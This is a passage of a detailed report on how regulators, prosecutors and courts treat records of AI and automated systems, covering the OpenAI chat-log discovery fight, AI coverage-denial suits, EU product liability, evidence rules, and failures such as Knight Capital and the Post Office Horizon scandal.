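As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have penalised an organisation specifically for missing AI records, although a small or unpublished settlement could have escaped notice. PYMNTS is right that enforcement involving AI has begun without new AI rules, but the better-known cases usually concern what a company claimed about its AI or what the AI did to people.

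In fiscal 2025, the SEC charged the founder of the start-up Nate with raising more than $42 million through false statements about its use of AI. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its AI underwriting for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants and had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. This is close to the loan case, and the settlement required better written controls. But the alleged violations were discrimination and inaccurate explanations, and a lender that had kept no usable records might have been harder to pursue.

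The absence of penalties doesn't show that organisations are keeping good AI records. The main EU logging duties don't yet apply, and many American duties are ambiguous. Enforcers may also fail to notice breaches, and the best evidence for this comes from New York City.

Since July 2023 New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law doesn't require a log of each hiring decision, but anyone can look online for the documents it does require.

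*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, examined how New York City enforces its law on automated hiring tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints, and had received two. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of possible non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

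These are only possible breaches, and 32 companies is a small sample. But the comparison is unusually informative because both sides examined the same firms, and a few borderline judgments could not explain the gap between one and 17. A department that misses breaches of a duty to publish will probably do worse at checking logs kept on a company's own servers.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because it applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgment, and the employer makes the first assessment of whether its tool does. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't count. An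 inspector who finds no AI log will face the same uncertainty unless the organisation also has to record that it used AI.

### What prosecutors will now ask

The Justice Department's memorandum of 3 December 2026 instructs prosecutors who are already investigating a company to ask whether its records "permit a reliable account" of events and whether it had good reason to use zero data retention. It does not require a log or set a penalty for lacking one. The first such guidance on AI, issued in September 2024, told prosecutors to ask whether a company had assessed the risks of the technology it used, as Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* reported. A company could answer that question with a policy document, but it needs evidence from particular events to answer the 2026 question about its records.

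The memorandum applies more widely than its name for AI, "Super Intelligence", suggests. *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Goudsward, 2026) reports that the department told employees on 6 October to use the phrase in most circumstances, following an order from President Trump. According to Robinson, a footnote ties the phrase to the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That definition would cover the scoring model that returned 612.

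American law can hold a company criminally responsible for what its employees and other agents do, but prosecutors have wide discretion over whether to charge it, so the guidance can change how companies behave. Mondaq's *DOJ Releases AI-Related Compliance Guidance* quotes the policy prosecutors follow, under which they weigh the "adequacy and effectiveness" of the company's compliance programme both at the time of the offence and when they decide on charges. A company that starts keeping logs after a scandal can therefore get some credit, but only in the second assessment.

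A compliance programme can also affect the fine. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a convicted organisation starts with five points, and its score sets a range of multipliers for a base fine. Five points gives a range of 1 to 2. An effective programme takes off three points, which lowers the range to 0.4 to 0.8. With no other adjustments, the fine on a $10 million base would fall from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. Courts almost never grant this reduction. The US Sentencing Commission counted 11 cases among nearly 5,000 organisations sentenced over about thirty years. A good record is more likely to help in the charging decision than in sentencing.

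Robinson gives the example of an AI agent that reprices a supplier contract, emails the other company and books the order overnight. Suppose investigators later suspect the two companies of fixing the price. Under the memorandum, unexpected behaviour by an AI system doesn't by itself make the company guilty, but handing the task to a system doesn't protect the company either. If the company kept its instructions to the agent and the agent's messages, it may be able to show that nobody asked for a fixed price. Without those records, it looks much the same as a company whose manager told the agent to match a rival. An innocent company has a good reason to keep the record, even though no rule requires it to.

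This test covers more of the seven questions than the EU AI Act's logging article does, because it includes people's instructions, decisions and warnings as well as the system's actions. According to a related passage that Smalley quotes, technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do not establish that controls are effective. A line in an agent's prompt telling it to obey antitrust law would therefore be weak evidence of an effective control by itself.

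Companies will often be able to justify zero data retention. Prosecutors are also supposed to ask what other evidence the company kept, so a bank that stops its provider from storing prompts but copies them into its own archive should do well. A company that cites privacy law to justify keeping nothing will find it harder to defend itself. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights raised the privacy objection to the department's earlier pressure on companies to retain messages, arguing that the GDPR allows records about people to be kept only when needed and that the demand to record everything has no clear limit. The objection is reasonable for ordinary office chats but weaker where an agent can sign contracts or move money, because the company then needs the record for its own purposes as well.

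The incentive is weakest for a company that expects its records to be damaging. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to choose billing codes for Medicare. An engineer warns that the model picks the better-paid code whenever a chart is ambiguous, and a manager decides not to change it. The False Claims Act, a civil statute that the memorandum mentions, lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly submits false claims, and the warning would be excellent evidence that the hospital knew. Destroying the warning to obstruct an investigation is a serious crime, but it isn't a crime to run a system in which nobody writes warnings down, although prosecutors can now count that against the hospital's controls. According to Robinson, the memorandum doesn't treat poor controls as proof of a guilty state of mind for most offences, so the hospital might still be better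 off without the record.

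## What courts have ordered preserved, disclosed and admitted

A customer can sue a company that no regulator has looked at. If the refused loan applicant sues, a judge can order the lender to stop deleting material and hand over what it has, and can penalise it for what it lost.

### When deletion has to stop

The usual American authority on the preservation duty is *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 decision by a federal court in New York. Under it, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must suspend routine deletion and put a "litigation hold" on relevant material. The applicant's complaint that the lender turned her down for having had a child would probably trigger the duty. The hold also covers material that other companies store but the lender controls, so the lender may have to ask its model provider to stop deleting records after 30 days.

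Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets out what a court can do if electronic material is lost anyway. The rule applies only if the lender failed to take reasonable steps to keep the material and further discovery can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the applicant's case, the judge may order measures no greater than needed to cure the harm, such as letting her lawyers tell the jury about the deletion. Harsher measures require a finding that the lender meant to deprive her of the material. The judge may then presume that the material was unfavourable to the lender, instruct the jury to do the same, or decide the whole case against the lender.

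Even gross carelessness doesn't justify the harsher measures. A lender that forgot to switch off automatic deletion risks only curative measures, and a judge will struggle to cure the loss of a summary nobody can describe. The lender might also offer to replace the summary by running the language model on her file again. Her lawyers should resist that, since the new summary may not match the original.

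### The New York Times and OpenAI's chat logs

The most extensive court fight over AI records so far is about copyright. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train their models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeated those articles to users. The second allegation made users' conversations evidence. Other news publishers brought similar cases.

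In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was still deleting conversations. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. Four months later, OpenAI hadn't told her whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025). The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

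OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it had already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing. Wang replied that the deleted conversations might differ from the rest. She gave the hypothetical example of a user who used ChatGPT to get around the *Times*'s paywall, heard about the lawsuit and then asked OpenAI to erase the evidence. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order and said it was a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats for this reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

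The judges' reasoning was a sound reason to preserve the chats, but it rested on a hypothetical user. Wang later had OpenAI sample the logs to test the point, but the results are blacked out in the public court papers. The same reasoning applies to a lender whose loan officers can delete their own chats, because the surviving chats are not a fair sample of how they use the model.

The privacy objection was more serious. OpenAI (2025) told the court that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people, none of whom was a party to the case. Wang answered at a hearing that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever" (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case*, 2025). Neither answer would much reassure someone who deleted a conversation about an illness and expected it to be gone.

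The preservation order against OpenAI lasted four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed the company to resume ordinary deletion from 26 September. OpenAI had to keep what it had already preserved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving chats from accounts linked to about 90 web domains listed by the publishers, most of them small news sites. The agreement did not change the parties' ordinary duties under Rule 37(e).

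OpenAI told customers in June 2025 that the order also covered API traffic, except from customers with zero data retention. The order could therefore have required OpenAI to keep the summary of a loan applicant's file for longer than the lender's contract did, even though neither the applicant nor the lender was a party to the copyright suit. To see the summary, the applicant would have had to know it existed and persuade a court to give her access to material OpenAI was holding for another case.

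### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also asked to read a sample of 120 million conversations from the logs, then accepted OpenAI's figure of 20 million as a start. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In November 2025 Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed.

In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI objected that courts don't let people who sue Google "dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users". The comparison is only partly fair because OpenAI's product, unlike Gmail, wrote half of every chat, and the publishers were suing over what it wrote. Wang also pointed out that conversations unrelated to news mattered to OpenAI's fair use defence. OpenAI made a better argument in its December brief, that disclosure on this scale was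 out of proportion to the needs of the case.

Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that had satisfied Wang: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the publishers could do with the material. Stein also rejected OpenAI's proposal to run a search instead of handing over the sample, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

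By then OpenAI had delivered the sample, but Wang called it "unusable" because an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions a week before the deadline for gathering facts. In March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million conversations, which *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes as recently discovered. These dated from before OpenAI had a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they may be better evidence than the original sample.

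In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued, destroyed nearly all its API logs and kept deleting after the May 2025 order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say it replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the ones first chosen, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They also allege that it told the court it had no tool for searching its logs when it had already built one. They asked Wang to find that the logs show, or would have shown, systematic copying, and to tell the jury so.

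These are one side's allegations. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and find an "end run around proving their case". The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. If the allegation about search tools is right, it shows a general weakness in discovery, because a judge deciding whether a search is feasible depends heavily on what the company says about its own systems.

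The dispute is also an imperfect guide for someone contesting a single decision. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeated their work, which can be measured from anonymous logs. The loan applicant needs the log about her, and removing the names would make it useless. But most of the privacy objection no longer applies, because the private details in that log are her own.

### Refusals of care

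*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* is much closer to the loan case. In 2023, the families of two dead patients sued over their coverage under UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the federal insurance scheme. They allege that the insurer used an algorithm called nH Predict to refuse care after hospital stays, overriding doctors and breaching its insurance contracts. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. The dispute is therefore largely about what staff did with the output and what caused the refusal, the fifth and sixth of the seven questions.

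UnitedHealth tried to limit initial discovery to whether the tool had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. A judge refused in September 2025, partly because splitting discovery would cause delay and duplicate work (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). This was probably the most valuable ruling for the plaintiffs, because a few patients' files might show only that an employee signed each refusal. Company-wide records could show how often staff departed from the tool's prediction. If they almost never did, the signatures would be weak evidence that employees, rather than the tool, had made the decisions.

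*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) covered ten document requests and four written questions. On 9 March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), largely sided with the plaintiffs. The court granted requests wholly or partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* interprets the order as a sign that courts may require disclosure of how AI tools used in coverage decisions work.

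UnitedHealth then asked for 30 more days, citing the volume and complexity of records covering nearly a decade. The judge gave it until 29 April to hand over tens of thousands of documents (Hilton 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*). The judge thus allowed some extra time because of the volume of records but didn't excuse UnitedHealth from producing them. That seems right, since a company could otherwise avoid discovery by keeping its records disorganized.

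The case is still far from trial. In May the court set a new September deadline for the plaintiffs' experts on whether the case can proceed as a class action. By August the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline for doing so, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the algorithm caused the refusals.

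Companies often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. In American courts this usually affects who may see the material and where, since a judge can allow only the other side's lawyers and experts to see it. In the OpenAI case, the publishers' teams had to inspect training data on OpenAI's laptops in a single room in San Francisco, and they paid for many flights to do so.

### Hiring software and the question of who holds the data

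In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's software, which many employers use to screen candidates, disadvantaged people over 40. In 2025 a federal court in California provisionally let the case proceed on behalf of other applicants, so the parties had to find out which employers had used the AI features. HR Dive reported that in July the judge ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on features from HiredScore, a company Workday bought after the suit began. A month later, the list was to go to an outside administrator.

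That list would help answer the first question, whether an employer used AI at all. The plaintiffs also asked for Workday's customers' applicant data, but on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday produce it. A party to a lawsuit has to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control", and under Workday's standard contract, customers own their content. CDF Labor Law (2026) stresses that this clause was important to the ruling.

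Under this reasoning, a supplier can write a contract that keeps the evidence out of a suit against it, even when the data are on its own servers. The plaintiffs can still subpoena the employers, and employers in California must keep the data for four years. But subpoenaing hundreds of employers costs far more than sending one request to Workday. The loan applicant would be in a better position because she is suing the lender, which is the customer in the equivalent contract.

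Beeler also refused to order disclosure of Workday's bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney–client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results. Privilege is useful here because a company that had to publish every test might stop testing. But it also lets a company learn that its system treats older applicants worse without showing the tests to the people suing it. Those people may still run their own tests, but they need the applicant data that Workday didn't have to produce.

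### The EU's new rules on defective products

European courts traditionally order much less disclosure than American ones. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products marketed from 9 December 2026, changes this for claims over harm from defective products. It makes manufacturers liable for such harm without proof of fault, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

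Suppose a hospital's sepsis model gave a dying man a low score and raised no alert, and his family sues the company that built it. Under Article 9, the family first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the model was defective. To rebut that presumption, the company has to produce evidence.

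This is stronger than Rule 37(e), because the family doesn't have to prove that the company meant to hide anything. But a company that never logged the score has nothing to withhold. The directive partly addresses this with a separate presumption for products that break mandatory safety requirements. Its recitals give the example of a product without the logging capability that the law requires. The AI Act won't require that capability for AI in medical devices until August 2028.

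The directive has other limits. Its disclosure duty binds only the defendant, so if the family sues only the model's maker, they need to use national procedure to get the hospital's logs. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data files, but not the financial loss or discrimination in a refused loan, so the applicant could not use it.

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were slow. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that about a third had published draft bills. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* describes similar delays. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the starting date also had to be corrected, and that the rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December. A directive doesn't bind one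 private party against another, so a family in a country that missed the deadline may have to rely on the old national rules, which the judge would interpret as far as possible in line with the new ones.

### Getting the record before a jury

A party that has obtained a log still has to get it admitted, though authentication is seldom the main difficulty. Since 2017, US federal rules have let a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic system produces accurate results, instead of testifying in court. A similar certificate can use hash values to show that a copy matches the original. Courts also still rely on Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), which covers evidence about a process or system. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a memo to the rules committee warned that repealing the rule could disturb how courts treat simple machine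 evidence. English courts go further and presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

The rule against hearsay restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true. The federal rules define a statement as something a person makes, so a score that a model produced by itself is not hearsay in most American courts. An entry that a person wrote can be hearsay, but the exception for business records covers it if someone with knowledge made it at about the time of the event, the business regularly made and kept such records, and nothing suggests that it is untrustworthy.

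| Item | What it is offered to show | Likely route into evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 612 | What the model returned | Testimony or a certificate about the scoring system |
| Language model's summary | What the officer had on his screen | The same, because nobody is relying on the summary's truth |
| Officer's note, offered by the lender | Why he refused | Business record, if officers routinely write such notes |
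| Officer's note, offered by the applicant | Why he refused | The opposing party's own statement |
| Reruns of the model after the complaint | How often it omits the letter | Expert testimony |

The reruns aren't admissible as business records because the lender would be making them for the lawsuit. The officer's note has the same problem if he writes it after hearing about the complaint. The rules favour records that a company makes routinely, which are also better evidence.

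A gap in the records can also be evidence. If the lender's software logs each document an officer opens, the applicant may use the absence of an entry for the letter to argue that the officer never opened it. This works only if the logging is regular, because otherwise the lender can reply that a missing entry proves nothing.

### Proposed Rule 707

Authentication doesn't test whether a model's conclusions are reliable. If an expert witness testified that the applicant was a poor credit risk, the judge would have to apply Rule 702, which requires that the testimony help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. A lender that offered the score of 612 to prove the same thing, without an expert, might avoid this scrutiny. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four requirements to machine-generated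 evidence whenever Rule 702 would have applied to a witness giving the same evidence. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

The proposal would not cover most of the uses in the table. When the applicant offers the summary to show what the officer read, she isn't asking the jury to trust the model. The proposal would apply when a party relies on the output as an opinion. The lender would then need to show what data the model received and how the method worked on that application, which would be very hard without a record of the inputs and the model version. Companies that want to rely on their models in court would therefore have a reason to keep records.

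The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports more than 70 written comments and two hearings on proposed Rule 707. Many of the comments were hostile. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) complained that "machine-generated" is so vague that, read literally, it includes a computer printout. In *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026), the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, also found the rule too broad, according to Proskauer. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that other critics called it premature or feared long side-disputes about admissibility.

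A better definition could fix the vagueness. The concern about side-disputes is harder to answer, because a small claimant may not be able to afford a hearing on the reliability of a model that her opponent understands far better. But without the rule, she has to challenge the score before the jury without any more information.

The committee declined to advance the proposal in May 2026 and scheduled a conference with technical experts and practitioners for 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away, even if the committee revives the rule.

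### What jurors do with an overruled machine

A hospital deciding whether to store AI findings may worry about how they would look in court. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. They asked 1,334 American adults to read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and to judge whether the radiologist was legally liable. Depending on the group, the radiologist had used no AI, had used AI that also missed the problem, or had overruled AI that found it. Two further groups also learned the AI's error rate.

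| Missed condition | Found liable when AI missed it too | Found liable when AI had flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

These figures come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells radiology software. The post also reports that, for the brain bleed, the 72.9% fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms. AuntMinnie's trade report *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* confirms the direction of both effects.

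*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists, and 32% reported concern about their legal position when they overrode the AI. A stored record of a correct warning that a radiologist overrode is damaging evidence, so a hospital's lawyer might well suggest not storing it. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images.

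The experiment doesn't show that deletion would be the better strategy, though. A hospital has to choose its storage policy before it knows which AI findings are right, and a record showing that the AI also missed the bleed helps the radiologist. The experiment also didn't include a hospital that had deleted the AI's finding, and jurors who heard about that might be harsher still. Participants read short descriptions alone, whereas real jurors hear days of evidence and deliberate.

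The result on error rates gives hospitals a reason to keep more records. A radiologist who wants to show that half of the AI's alarms are false needs a record of past alarms and how they turned out. The same team's follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested with 282 participants whether the radiologist's own behaviour affects perceived liability. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that it can. One option is to read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, but a radiologist can prove this only if the system logs both readings.

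All this evidence concerns lay jurors. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) examines the question for countries where court-appointed experts help determine liability, including much of Europe.

### Who gets this far

The publishers count at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences in their dispute over OpenAI's evidence, and OpenAI says it has spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars". Few people can afford such a dispute. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant who is refused a $20,000 loan and sues alone can recover her actual losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and her lawyer's fees. Paying experts to rerun a language model could easily cost more than the loan. *Lokken* and *Mobley* are financially viable largely because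 their lawyers hope to represent thousands of people.

A claimant also needs some evidence for her suspicions before she can ask for the records, because American courts can dismiss a suit before discovery begins if the complaint doesn't contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. According to his complaint, Derek Mobley received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which is a fair sign that no person had read the application. Someone whose refusal letter arrives after a week, signed by an officer and with no mention of a model, has no comparable evidence to put in a complaint.

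## What investigations of past failures could reconstruct

Regulators, official inquiries and reporters with leaked documents have seen records that few claimants could obtain. Six completed investigations show how many of the seven questions those records could answer. Most of the systems involved were conventional rule-based software, and none was a language model. The cases therefore reveal little about why a model produces a particular output, but much more about the records that any automated system needs, such as those showing which version ran, who changed an entry and what staff did with the result.

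### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indexes fell about 5% in five minutes and soon recovered. More than 300 stocks and funds lost over 60%, and some shares that had traded above $30 sold for a penny. Traders suspected that buyers had suddenly withdrawn. To check this, staff at the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates derivatives, had to rebuild the order books, which list the offers to buy and sell at each price.

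The CFTC had a full analysis of the main share-index future by early July because a single exchange held that order book. Shares traded in many places, and each exchange or industry body kept its own audit trail in its own format. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) recounts that staff tried to combine these trails but failed because they couldn't reliably spot duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence. They instead used order-book data from four exchanges, totaling more than 5.3 billion records. The work took nearly five months and covered an estimated 90% of the day's trades and orders.

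The two agencies' staffs published their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) within twelve days of the crash, and the final report followed on 1 October (SEC 2010). According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the report concluded that one trader's automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts triggered the crash. The algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

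In April 2015 the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from west London, with manipulating the same futures market and contributing to the conditions behind the crash. Fortune (2015) reported that US regulators had never before alleged that manipulation played a part. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them. He also admitted the agency's civil allegations in a proposed settlement that the CFTC (2016) announced.

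His admissions are good evidence of what he did but weaker evidence of how much of the fall he caused. Even a perfect order book would not have settled the matter, because it records the orders people placed but not whether they meant to honour them. Most audit trails also identified the broker but not the customer, so a pattern spread across several brokers was hard to see. The SEC then required a consolidated audit trail, which was meant to bring the scattered records together and identify the customers. Investigating an AI agent that works across three companies' systems involves the same problems with duplicate records and mismatched clocks, on a smaller scale.

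### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a botched software update. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains the failure in close detail.

Knight's order router took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the market until it had filled the original. The router ran on eight servers, which all still held an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old function. Knight later wrote new code that reused a switch that had once turned Power Peg on. In July 2012 a technician installed the new code on seven servers and missed the eighth.

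When the market opened, seven of Knight's servers worked properly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customer's order had been filled. Knight's engineers then removed the new code from the seven good servers, which made them run Power Peg as well. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Investigators could be this precise because they could establish which code was on each server and because the software was deterministic, so the old code with the switch on would behave the same way every time. Most of the evidence was also hard for Knight to alter, since every trade left a record at an exchange. Investigators could therefore answer the second question, about the version, unusually completely, and that answer largely settled the sixth, about the cause.

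The SEC still took more than fourteen months to publish its account. Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets. The SEC found that nobody checked the technician's work and that no written procedure required a check. These findings matter more for preventing another failure than the reason the technician missed a server, which the order doesn't explain.

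Knight also had a warning. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. The emails were excellent evidence afterwards but useless for oversight, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them.

A lender could have a version problem like Knight Capital's. If it updates its instructions to a language model on only seven of eight servers, a log with one version number for the whole service will be wrong for the loan applications that reach the eighth. The lender therefore has to log the version used for each request.

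### Cigna's claim reviews

The health insurer Cigna has a system called PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis", which checks whether the billing code for a test matches a diagnosis that Cigna accepts as a reason for it. If they match, the system pays the claim. If they don't, the claim goes to one of Cigna's doctors, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

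In March 2023, ProPublica, working with the Capitol Forum, reported that internal Cigna documents showed the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Each doctor received a monthly scorecard of cases cleared, and one doctor had denied 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said 50 claims took ten seconds.

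Some reviews could have taken much longer than the average of 1.2 seconds, but not many. At that average, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. In that time, the doctors could have given five-minute reviews to 1,200 claims, or 0.4%, if they spent no time on the rest. If the figures are right, the doctors can have read hardly any of these patients' files.

This is rare evidence on the fifth question, what the person did with the output. The denial letters carried a doctor's signature, which is the only evidence of review in most files. Cigna seems to have kept the timing and volume figures to track its doctors' productivity, but they were a far better test of human review than the signatures. As with a hospital's access log, though, it is easier to use these figures to rule out a proper review than to prove that one took place.

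Cigna replied that the story was "riddled with factual errors". It said PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically. According to Cigna, PxDx denials make up less than 1% of its total claims and come after the patient has been treated. The company also said the system only sorts codes and uses no algorithms or AI. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* adds that, according to Cigna, a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

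Most of this concerns how much harm the denials did, and it is fair, but it doesn't explain the 1.2 seconds. A limit of 50 claims at a time is consistent with the former doctor's description, and a 94% payment rate doesn't show how doctors handled the other 6%. How Cigna measured the time is still not public, so the interpretation of that figure could change.

Two congressional inquiries followed, according to HealthLeaders, and patients sued. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, shows how hard the first question can be for a patient. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that no such letter existed for three of the six plaintiffs. Those three argued that Cigna routinely hid its use of the system, but they had no evidence of their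 own. The court found that PxDx hadn't handled their claims, so they couldn't sue over it.

A fourth plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, by contrast, said that a 2016 letter from Cigna had mentioned PxDx, but that he learned what the term meant only from the 2023 article. The court relied on the letter when it ruled that he had filed two of his claims too late. Cigna (2025) then denied in its formal answer that it had sent the letter.

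The court did let the central complaint go ahead. Cigna's insurance plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and the judge held that an algorithm's decision doesn't meet that requirement just because a medical director "pushes the button". He assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as judges must at that stage. Cigna denies them, including the 1.2-second figure. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which proposed that the plaintiffs apply for class-action status in late October. The plaintiffs had not yet established in court what a few leaked spreadsheets had suggested three years earlier.

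### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon, the accounting system of Britain's Post Office, did the most serious harm of the six. The Post Office introduced it from 1999, and Fujitsu ran it. Most branches belonged to self-employed subpostmasters, whom the Post Office held liable for missing money. When a branch had less cash than Horizon recorded, the Post Office demanded the difference and often alleged theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people. The Post Office prosecuted about 700 of them itself, so the supposed victim also ran the investigation and controlled what material the defence received.

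Some of the shortfalls recorded by Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, were not real losses. In 2015 a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a transfer of £8,000 to a smaller branch. The screen froze, and she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found more than a hundred similar incidents going back to 2010.

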